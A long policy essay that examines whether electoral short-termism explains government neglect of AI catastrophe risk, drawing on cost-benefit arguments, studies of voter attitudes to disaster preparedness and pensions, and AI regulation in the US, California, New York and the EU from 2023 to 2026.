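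The cost-benefit case also looks much weaker outside the United States. Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and, he believed, uses a value of life about a fifth as high. If Britain paid for the whole package alone, the benefit to its people would be about a twenty-fifth of the benefit to Americans, or roughly $26 billion for $400 billion of spending. Even under the assumptions that give America a return of 20 to 1, Britain's costs would slightly exceed its benefits. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone.

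Ord also denied that concern for future generations must lead to extreme demands. Many moral outlooks treat extinction as especially bad for reasons that don't depend on adding up trillions of lives. A conservative who follows Edmund Burke in seeing society as a partnership between generations might not want the present generation to be the last of 10,000. Others may believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, but that there are limits to what a government can force some people to give up for others. Most people who think foreigners matter equally don't conclude that their government should give away most of its budget.

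There is some evidence that such attitudes are common. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. A politician might therefore win more support by talking about grandchildren than about statistical lives. Ord thought so, arguing that cost-benefit analysis has some influence on civil servants who have to apply it but little on voters or politicians, and that many of the people it would help find it boring or even repellent.

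Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a test for deciding which policies to fund, and that advocates could use longtermist arguments to win support for policies that pass it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it suggests that a policy can be in voters' interests by a wide margin and still need some other argument to pass a legislature.

### One or two terms away

Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't require the danger to come soon. They spread it evenly over a century and acknowledge that the critical period for AI might be more than a decade away. But the timing matters a great deal to a politician. If Ord's 10 per cent risk from AI is spread over a hundred years, the chance of a catastrophe during any one four-year term is about 0.4 per cent. If all of it falls in the next eight years, the chance is about 5 per cent in each of the two terms, so an incumbent's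 exposure is about twelve times as high even though the total risk is the same.

According to the shortest forecasts current in 2026, AI will match people across most kinds of work before the US president elected in 2028 leaves office. The longest forecasts place this six or more presidential elections away. Forecasters have sometimes underestimated the speed of progress. In 2022, machine-learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Shulman and Thornley note that in the same year, AI performance on two out of four tests exceeded the range that forecasters had considered 90 per cent likely only ten months earlier.

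If the short forecasts are right, distance in time does little to explain political inaction on AI risk. Even a voter who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year takes only 32 per cent off the value of a benefit eight years away. The extra impatience that Growiec and Prettner expect in people who fear extinction also has less time to add up. A minister who expected a serious danger to her own constituents by 2032 could not justify doing nothing on the grounds that the danger was far off.

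A forecast of when AI will match human workers does not give a date for a disaster. The systems could exist for many years before anything went badly wrong, and nothing might go wrong at all. If something did, the people who made the crucial decisions might have left office by then. An American president in a second term cannot stand again, so even a danger four years away may fall to a successor.

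### Near dangers that governments still neglect

Shulman and Thornley don't expect governments to follow their advice automatically. They write that many people would benefit from a safer world, but working for one is in few people's interests, because a campaigner bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians have little reason to take up the cause while most voters are unaware of the risk.

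Pandemics show that awareness of a risk may not be enough to make governments act. COVID-19 has killed more than 1.2 million Americans, and one estimate puts its cost to the United States at $16 trillion. On that estimate, Shulman and Thornley calculate that it would be worth paying up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. This argument doesn't rely on speculation about unprecedented events. Yet Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

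Legislators cut many other things from the same bill, so this is only one piece of evidence. But distance in time and a lack of vivid examples can't easily explain why they cut pandemic prevention while people were still dying of COVID-19. They may have cut it because voters don't see the harm that prevention averts, which would be no less of a problem for AI. Forecasts that AI risk is near give present voters a reason to want protection, but don't help them see whether they are getting it.

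### Lock-in mostly harms later people

The argument from present interests is also much weaker for lock-in than for mass death. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. But if AI helped a regime to hold power for 300 years, the population stayed constant, and people alive at the start lived for another 40 years on average, those people would live only about 13 per cent of the life-years under that regime. Voters could have excellent reasons to resist it for their own sake, but most of the harm would fall on people born later.

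A method that counts only deaths would miss the harm done by a tyranny that killed few people. Ord's 10 per cent estimate covers any AI catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent tyranny. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10 per cent as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. If some of that risk is of tyranny without mass death, they have overestimated the number of lives at stake and left out the loss of freedom.

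In principle, cost-benefit analysis can include whatever people would pay to protect their descendants' freedom. But that amount depends on how much present voters care, which is what worries critics who accuse democracies of presentism. So a government that looked after its present citizens perfectly might take good precautions against an engineered pandemic but poor ones against a tyranny that was mild at first.

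### Speculative risks and present harms

Some critics think governments already pay too much attention to speculative dangers from AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out this view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates harms from automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from harms such as algorithmic discrimination, election misinformation and the mistreatment of workers who train AI. They also explain why companies might welcome this shift. A rule against discrimination could cost a company money this year, whereas research on superintelligence doesn't threaten its current business.

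Loi and his co-authors object to multiplying a small probability by a nearly infinite number of future people, so that extinction outweighs every present concern. This objection doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley, who leave future people out. Loi and his co-authors also complain of false precision, because nobody can observe how often human-level AI leads to disaster and the probabilities are only personal judgements. That complaint applies fully, since the 10 per cent for AI and the 0.1 points are both judgements of this kind. The right response is probably to check whether a policy still makes sense if the guesses are badly wrong. The cheap AI research does, but the full package may not.

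Many people claim that concern about future AI catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

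Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, some people read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple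 tests and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has only so many sittings and a regulator only so many engineers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, therefore leaves open whether one concern displaces another in official agendas, funding and regulation.

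Loi and his co-authors note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, ran a fellowship that placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that the foundation had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This evidence shows that people worried about long-run risk have had access and money. To show that their efforts displaced work on present harms, one would also need to know what Heinrich's office or the foundation would otherwise have done about those harms.

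Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find a similar gap in the wider argument. Critics say that talk of extinction encourages investment in AI and so distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on both extinction risk and present harms.

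The two concerns sometimes call for the same measures. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems can make other catastrophes more likely. Loi and his co-authors suggest that violations of human rights could erode democracy, leaving it too weak to coordinate against a larger threat. If an outside auditor finds that a welfare agency can no longer explain or change its AI system's decisions, the finding helps a claimant who lost her benefits this month, and it may also help a government that needs to replace the system ten years later.

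## Whether voters and politicians discount the future

The case against elected governments depends on voters giving politicians no credit for preparing for disasters. Researchers can test this for floods and storms, because governments have spent money on them for decades and people have voted many times since. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so most of the evidence concerns natural disasters and pensions.

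### Votes after real disasters

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data on America's 3,141 counties but leaving out Alaska, which does not report its votes by county. For each election, they compared each county's vote for the president's party with the federal disaster money it had received in the previous three years. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county's usual politics could not distort the result.

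When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. The estimated effects of preparedness spending were slightly negative, but too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

Healy and Malhotra's figure of $15 saved for each dollar of preparedness comes from similar data. When preparedness spending over two presidential terms rose by 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, damage over the next term fell by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar. Adding the savings in later terms, with allowances for interest and wear on the dams, brings the total to about $15. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project would probably save less than the average one, because officials may have funded the most urgent projects first. About half of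 the benefit arrived within a few years, so voters were ignoring gains that most of them would live to see.

Despite their paper's title, Healy and Malhotra's own checks count against short-sightedness as the reason voters don't reward spending on preparedness. If voters cared only about the recent past, money spent in the year before an election should have had a larger effect than money spent over three years, but the effects were similar. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president could easily have claimed credit for them. They didn't respond to especially large projects either, which should be easier to notice.

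Voters apparently rewarded direct payments rather than disaster relief in general. Payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's ruined crop, won votes, but relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, did not, even though both came after the disaster. Most preparedness money is spent on flood works, training and other things that people share. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for the part paid directly to individuals is too imprecise to show whether those payments would win votes too.

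This changes how the study's findings bear on electoral short-termism. A preference for private payments over shared protection would lead governments to neglect flood walls even if everyone were perfectly patient. It would also lead them to neglect shared benefits that arrive tomorrow.

### Why a sensible voter might punish the dam-builder

In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who produce the same pattern. These voters are certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect those leaders at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, explains how this can happen. Voters don't know how likely a disaster is or which politicians are corrupt, and a corrupt politician favours even useless prevention projects because he can take a share of the money.

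Suppose that 20 politicians out of 100 are corrupt and always build a dam. The 80 honest ones know how dangerous the river is and build only when the town needs protection, which is 30 per cent of the time. Honest politicians therefore build 24 dams and corrupt ones build 20. A voter who sees a new dam should put the chance that its builder is corrupt at 45 per cent, up from 20 per cent before she saw it.

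An honest politician who wants to keep her job may now decide against a dam that the town needs. If such decisions mean that honest politicians build only 10 per cent of the time, they will build 8 dams while corrupt politicians still build 20, and the chance that a builder is corrupt rises to 71 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the problem can sustain itself, since each voter is right to distrust politicians who build dams even though the town floods without them.

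Disasters can also change how people vote for reasons that have little to do with impatience. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) contains a model in which events outside a leader's control change election results because they change what voters can learn about the leader. A flood lets people see how quickly the president sends help, but they probably learn much less from it about whether he spent the right amount on dams three years earlier. So the voting record alone can't show that voters are short-sighted, because well-informed reasoning could produce the same record.

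Hartmann tested part of this reasoning in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. In 2015 one flood killed 106 people and displaced 230,000. He asked people to imagine that a flood had just happened and to choose between two candidates for parliament. He randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness and on relief, and whether the work had succeeded.

People rewarded candidates more for working on relief than for working on preparedness. But they valued preparedness that had reduced the damage about as much as relief that had reached victims. Each person made the choice six times, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed seemed to become more willing to reward it. Hartmann found no evidence that suspicion of corruption explained people's low expectations of preparedness. His results support Gailmard and Patty on the importance of uncertainty,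 but leave open whether voters fear that politicians will steal the money or simply doubt that protections such as dams will work.

### What people say when asked

Election results show what voters rewarded, which may not be what they wanted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked Americans directly, surveying 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

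People often give surveys the answer that sounds responsible, and Gilens and colleagues tried to guard against this. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down whatever came to mind about spending on disasters. About 30 per cent brought up prevention, nearly as many as brought up relief. They also presented arguments for both kinds of spending. Hearing the case for either kind slightly reduced support for the other, by a similar amount.

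In the most relevant test of the charge against elections, people considered descriptions of an imaginary governor seeking another term. In some, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others the governor had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. On the full scale of voting intentions, prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as relief did.

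Gilens and colleagues suggest that Healy and Malhotra found no reward for prevention because voters rarely hear about it. Journalists cover the relief effort after a hurricane, but few people know what the president spent on drainage. In the survey, by contrast, respondents learned what the governor had done from the question itself.

The wording of the American survey is probably a second reason. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention for respondents as "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which encourages people to assume that the spending works. In Malawi, the difference between relief and preparedness largely disappeared once people knew that the preparedness had succeeded. The American survey may have removed voters' usual doubt about whether prevention works, as well as giving them information they normally lack.

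Gilens and colleagues also looked for votes on real spending, and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 devoted to preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82 per cent). Texans, for example, approved $800 million for flood mitigation. Voters approved 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to them at general elections over a similar period. At that rate about eight of the eleven would have passed, so disaster preparation was not noticeably more popular than other causes. Some of the votes also followed a recent disaster. The result still counts against the idea that voters refuse to pay for protection when asked plainly.

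In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found weaker enthusiasm for preparedness. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as reluctance, since preparedness is the better investment, whereas Gilens and colleagues interpret it as support. Both readings are fair, but the median respondent favoured relief far less than the federal government did, which spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

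Information made some difference. Bechtel and Mannino told one group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million it received from people who weren't told this. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. It was modest given the size of the claimed savings, and Bechtel and Mannino measured it immediately, so they cannot say whether it would have lasted until an election.

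Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than people who had not. This held whether they measured exposure by respondents' own reports or by records of injuries and damage in each county. People who live through a flood may learn how terrible floods are without learning that dams work. The finding is evidence against the hope that a small disaster will teach voters to prepare for a large one.

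### Delay, doubt and impatience

The pension experiment by Jacobs and Matthews is still the most direct attempt to find out why people discount later benefits. Each of the 1,067 respondents read a short briefing that described the proposed Social Security reform and put the funding crisis 5, 10 or 40 years away. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 higher when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, which is about the same as the gap between people with and without a college degree. Half of the drop came between 5 and 10 years, and the rest, between 10 and 40 years, was too small to distinguish from chance.

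People's reasoning did not closely follow the standard economic model. In some versions of the briefing, the return on taxpayers' money fell from about 15 per cent a year to 2 per cent as the delay grew. In others it stayed at 2.9 per cent whatever the delay. Longer delays reduced support by about the same amount in both cases. An investor would care a lot about that difference in returns, but voters either missed it or found it too hard to work out. The discounting formula for the flood wall is therefore at best a rough guide to how voters behave.

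The evidence that doubt matters more than impatience rests on one kind of distrust, the belief that officials waste taxpayers' money. Among people who thought officials waste a lot, moving the benefit from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18.4 points on a 100-point scale, but the delay had no detectable effect on other people. General suspicion that politicians are crooked did not make people more sensitive to the delay, nor did disapproval of the current president or Congress.

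This result needs some caution. The 18-point figure comes from a question about willingness to pay, and only from respondents who had not read an assurance that the plan would work. On the broader measure of support, the link between trust and delay was not statistically significant. Jacobs and Matthews also tried to reduce people's doubts by telling some of them that experts agreed the plan would succeed, but this barely changed their beliefs. So the experiment randomly varied delay but did not successfully vary doubt, and people who think the government wastes money may differ from others in ways that also affect how they think about the future.

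Bechtel and Mannino found a stronger link with patience. The most patient third of their respondents gave preparedness about 2 percentage points more of the budget than the least patient third, and their support for a local flood dam was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Trust in government made no clear difference. These are correlations, and results for a dam may not apply to pensions, but they suggest that impatience has some bearing on voters' choices. On the available evidence, doubt seems more important, partly because the evidence for it comes from several quite different experiments.

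If doubt is a large part of the problem, more credible promises should help. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) reports three further experiments on representative samples of Americans, which found that support for public investment depends on whether the institutions in charge make the promise credible. One threat to credibility is time inconsistency, which occurs when the best policy to promise today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. For example, a government that has saved money for future floods could win more votes by spending it on something else.

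Voters have some reason to expect governments to shift money away from preparedness. Federal preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire services, was $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election. It fell to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, as the government turned its attention to terrorism.

The evidence so far concerns benefits that many respondents would live to receive. Presentism also implies that people should lose interest in benefits that arrive after they are dead. Barnfield tested this in an experiment with 2,405 Britons. A longer delay lowered support for a policy, but the number of lives saved mattered more, and support did not drop sharply when the benefits would arrive after the respondent's death, as it would if people were purely selfish. Respondents may have been thinking of their children, or may have thought that saving lives was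 right whenever it happened. They were also not spending their own money, which makes generosity easier.

### Politicians who misjudge their voters

Even if voters want more prevention, politicians might not know it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a study of both groups by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. Voters wanted more preparedness and more relief, but state legislators tended to believe that the public cared more about relief. The legislators adjusted their decisions to what they thought voters wanted and were more willing to spend on relief.

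However, voters' enthusiasm may be less informative than it looks. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents to Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's survey thought on average that their states should spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. Respondents did not have to give anything up to ask for these increases, so a legislator with a fixed budget would be wise to ask what voters would cut.

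Politicians elsewhere also have a low opinion of voters. For *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Lucas, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2024) interviewed nearly a thousand politicians in 11 democracies and surveyed more than 12,000 citizens. The politicians mostly doubted that voters decide by thinking carefully about policy, while the citizens described voters more positively. Citizens may well flatter themselves, so the difference doesn't show that the politicians are wrong. But a minister who expects no credit for preventing a disaster will behave much the same whether or not voters would actually give her credit.

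Government spending on relief is consistent with this kind of calculation. Between 1985 and 2004, the American federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8 per cent more relief for each additional percentage point of its vote that went to the president's party at the last election, even after allowing for damage. Preparedness spending did not follow votes in this way. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told the researchers that the growing emphasis on relief came partly from criticism that focused on failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

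If elections make politicians impatient, their choices should change as polling day approaches. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas gave more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada a hypothetical decision about a bridge, and found that their choices did not depend on how close the next election was. This counts against the strongest version of the electoral calendar argument. However, voters would not see the answers, and councillors may find it easier to be far-sighted in a questionnaire than in a budget meeting three months before polling day. Councillors also have fewer chances than presidents to win votes by spending.

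In *Political Budget Cycles*, Mandon and Cazals (2019) pooled earlier research on whether leaders change spending, taxes or deficits around elections. They concluded that leaders do, but that published research exaggerates how much. A small election-year increase in spending doesn't establish that governments neglect dangers decades away, since a government could do either without the other.

### Longer terms and last terms

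If short terms lead politicians to neglect the future, longer terms should reduce that neglect. Researchers can rarely test this, because countries with long terms differ from countries with short ones in many other ways. But a few legislatures have assigned their members longer or shorter terms by lot, which allows a fairer comparison.

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, members of the lower house drew lots to decide who would serve two years and who would serve four. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, found that members with longer terms did more legislative work. They think this is because legislative work takes time to produce results, and a member with only two years may not be there to benefit. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied state senators in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas who were randomly assigned two-year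 or four-year terms. Those with two-year terms introduced fewer bills and missed more votes, but did not seem more responsive to their constituents. They also raised and spent more campaign money.

These are unusually clean comparisons, and they suggest that very short terms waste politicians' time. They are much weaker evidence about how politicians treat dangers in 2070, because a senator can work hard and still introduce many short-sighted bills. The difference between two-year and four-year terms is also small compared with the forty years over which a flood wall or an AI rule might bring benefits.

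Term limits offer a different test, because politicians who cannot stand again have no election to worry about. In Brazil, mayors in places without local media were more corrupt when they could not seek re-election. But Brazilian legislators who were not standing again sent relatively more money to poor regions, while those who were standing favoured regions with many voters. Politicians who do not face re-election are apparently freer to follow their own preferences, which may be better or worse than their voters'. Neither finding suggests that leaders in their last term will do more for future generations.

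### When elected governments invest anyway

Some elected governments have imposed immediate costs to secure benefits much later. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs 2011) examines pension reforms in several democracies and identifies three conditions for this. Politicians must be reasonably safe from punishment at the next election, believe that the policy will leave society better off in the long run than the alternatives, and have institutions that let them pass it despite opposition from organised groups that would have to pay.

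Jacobs's second condition implies that elections alone do not explain why politicians fail to invest. On Jacobs's account, even a politician with a safe majority will do nothing if she doubts the forecast or expects a later government to waste the money. Voters in the pension experiment had similar doubts.

The American Social Security reform of 1983 illustrates all three. The programme's old-age fund was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time. A bipartisan commission negotiated a package of tax rises and benefit cuts, and Congress passed it with support from both parties. Because the parties shared responsibility, an angry voter could not easily punish one by supporting the other. Officials broadly accepted the actuaries' forecasts, and the commission let leaders bargain without fighting over every item in public.

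They also spread the costs over time. Payroll taxes rose within a few years, but the increase in the retirement age from 65 to 67 began only with people who turned 62 in 2000. Jacobs and Matthews note that the largest losses from the Reagan and Thatcher governments' pension cuts came more than a decade after the laws passed. The American law was still helping to pay for pensions a quarter of a century later. In 2008 the programme was still collecting more than it paid out, and its trustees expected the fund to last until 2041.

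The case is less encouraging than it first appears, because Congress acted when the cheques were about to stop and everyone could see what would happen if it didn't. It had also raised taxes for the same purpose only six years earlier, in 1977. Delaying the rise in the retirement age made the reform easier to pass by moving the cost into the future, whereas protection against a distant danger has to be paid for today. The reform is evidence that an approaching deadline can produce a long-lasting policy, but not that elected governments will act on a distant danger without one.

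### From floods and pensions to AI

Voters may discount the benefits of AI rules less than the benefits of pension reform. Jacobs and Matthews found the strongest effect of delay when they asked people whether they would pay for a plan themselves. A handful of companies would be the first to pay for compulsory safety tests of AI models, so most voters would not feel that they were giving anything up. That could change if companies persuaded people that the tests would eliminate their jobs or make useful products more expensive.

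Doubt about whether the rules work is likely to be a bigger obstacle for AI than for floods. Bechtel and Mannino could tell people what preparation might have saved in Hurricane Katrina. Nobody can offer a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and nobody knows how much a particular test would reduce the risk. Hartmann's respondents seemed to gain confidence in preparedness after seeing it succeed several times. Governments might be able to provide that kind of evidence for defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which happen often enough to be counted, but they cannot provide it for defences against a loss of human control.

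Gailmard and Patty's argument could apply to AI in an altered form. Voters know little about AI models and may suspect that large developers support regulation to burden smaller rivals. A politician who proposed strict tests would then look like the politician who built a dam. Voters who could not tell whether she was protecting the public or helping her friends would have reason to be wary, and their wariness might deter honest politicians from proposing such tests.

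The choice between relief and prevention also depends on the size of the disaster. After a cyberattack that cost a billion dollars, a government could compensate the victims and might win votes for doing so. After human extinction there would be no one to compensate, and after a disaster that killed half the population, the survivors would probably have more urgent concerns than rewarding a party for compensation. So the electoral reward for compensating victims instead of preventing harm should be strongest for disasters that only just meet the Californian definition of catastrophe. For the worst disasters, the remaining reasons for neglect are doubt, inattention and the hope that nothing will happen in this term.

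Lock-in, in which AI makes a regime permanent, is even further from anything in these experiments. The harms in them were flood damage and, in Barnfield's experiment, deaths, and a permanent regime might cause neither at first. People who care about saving lives after their own deaths might care just as much about their great-grandchildren's freedom, but nobody can infer that from how they divide money between dams and relief.

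An experiment on AI could borrow the design of the pension study. It would describe the same AI disaster to everyone but place it 5, 10 or 40 years away, then ask whether people would accept a rule that slowed progress now to reduce the risk. It would also need to vary how easily a later government could repeal the rule, and include a version in which the harm was a government that nobody could remove. The researchers should check when participants actually expect the disaster. In the pension study, half of those who read that Social Security's trouble was 40 years away still thought it would come within about 20, and people who already have strong opinions about AI might be even harder to persuade. If delay reduced support only among people who expected the next government to repeal the rule, making the rule more durable would do more to win their support than urging them to care about the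 future.

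## What elected governments have done about AI risk since 2023

Governments have made enough decisions about AI since 2023 to test whether electoral short-termism explains them. If it does, we would expect governments to act after voters have seen harm, retreat from rules shortly before their costs arrive, and prefer promises that fall due after the next election. If lobbying is the better explanation, policy should match what the companies with the most money want, regardless of when elections fall. If rivalry with China is the main obstacle, the American government should resist limits on AI throughout the electoral cycle but welcome rules that also hold China back.

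A single decision rarely shows which of these explanations apply. A president may oppose a safety law because his donors dislike it, he fears China and an election is near. The most informative cases involve a politician who cannot run for re-election, a rule that passed although rich companies fought it, or a retreat from regulation years before the next election. Officials may also delay because they don't know enough yet, which is hard to rule out in any of these cases.

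### The American executive orders

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It required developers training models with more than $10^{26}$ operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Its stated reasons ranged from fraud, bias and lost jobs to threats to national security. Biden acted before any AI disaster had happened. But the order required little extra work from companies, since the largest ones already ran safety tests, and Congress had not voted on it, so the next president could cancel it with a signature.

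Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. His party's platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation, and three days later he issued another order that set the goal of American dominance in AI. In Nordhaus's model of the electoral cycle, governments impose costs early in a term, but Trump began his by removing one. Rivalry with other countries explains the repeal better, and so does lobbying, because investors who disliked Biden's AI policy, including Marc Andreessen, had backed Trump's campaign. Voters who doubted in 2023 that the safety rules would last were right, since the order was repealed after fifteen months.

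Trump's position then barely moved as the midterm elections approached. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he signed an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The rivalry explanation predicts this steadiness. However, Trump cannot stand for president again, so elections put less pressure on him than on the legislators in his party.

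On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Many senators were thinking of child safety or states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of how much they cared about catastrophic risk. But technology companies had wanted the ban, so its defeat is some evidence against the idea that the industry can simply buy the policies it wants.

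### From a veto to three state laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that was much stronger than Biden's order. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

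Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. By his reasoning, a small model that helps run a power grid may be more dangerous than a large one that answers customers' questions. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He could not run for governor again, although many people expected him to run for president, so lobbying and sincere disagreement are both more plausible explanations for the veto than the date of the next state election.

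Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise the alarm. It doesn't require a means of shutting models down or an outside audit. Newsom said it would protect the public while letting the industry thrive. He probably signed this bill after rejecting the first because it left out the parts that companies most disliked. Visible harm can't explain the change, since no AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime. Lobbying seems to have decided how strict this law would be, but not whether there would be one.

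New York also weakened its AI safety bill before enacting it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only once legislators had agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. The law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul justified it by saying that the federal government had failed to protect the public and that leading technology states should share one standard.

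Illinois went further than California in 2026 with SB 315, which adds the yearly outside audits that California had dropped. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law after a trade association asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The dates these laws take effect offer some support for short-termism. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, two months after Hochul's re-election bid, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. An incumbent could therefore campaign on having signed a safety law before companies could complain about what it cost them. But legislatures usually give companies time to prepare, and California's law took effect ten months before the state's 2026 elections. Rivalry with China would also lead us to expect states to regulate more than Washington, because governors are not responsible for defence or foreign policy.

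### Duties postponed as they fell due

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties on "high-risk" systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. These systems make or shape important decisions about people, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties, mainly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The Commission also wanted to make European firms more competitive, and dozens of their chief executives had asked for a two-year pause. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

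Colorado, which had passed a similar law against discrimination by AI in 2024, retreated even further. The state first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to tell people when they use AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued and that no court had yet ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

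In both places, legislators accepted duties that were two years away and changed their minds when they were weeks away. This is the best evidence in the record for time inconsistency, but it is weaker evidence that elections cause it. The European delay moved the duties closer to the next European Parliament election, in June 2029, and Polis was in his last term. However, the national governments that also had to agree to the European delay face elections at other times.

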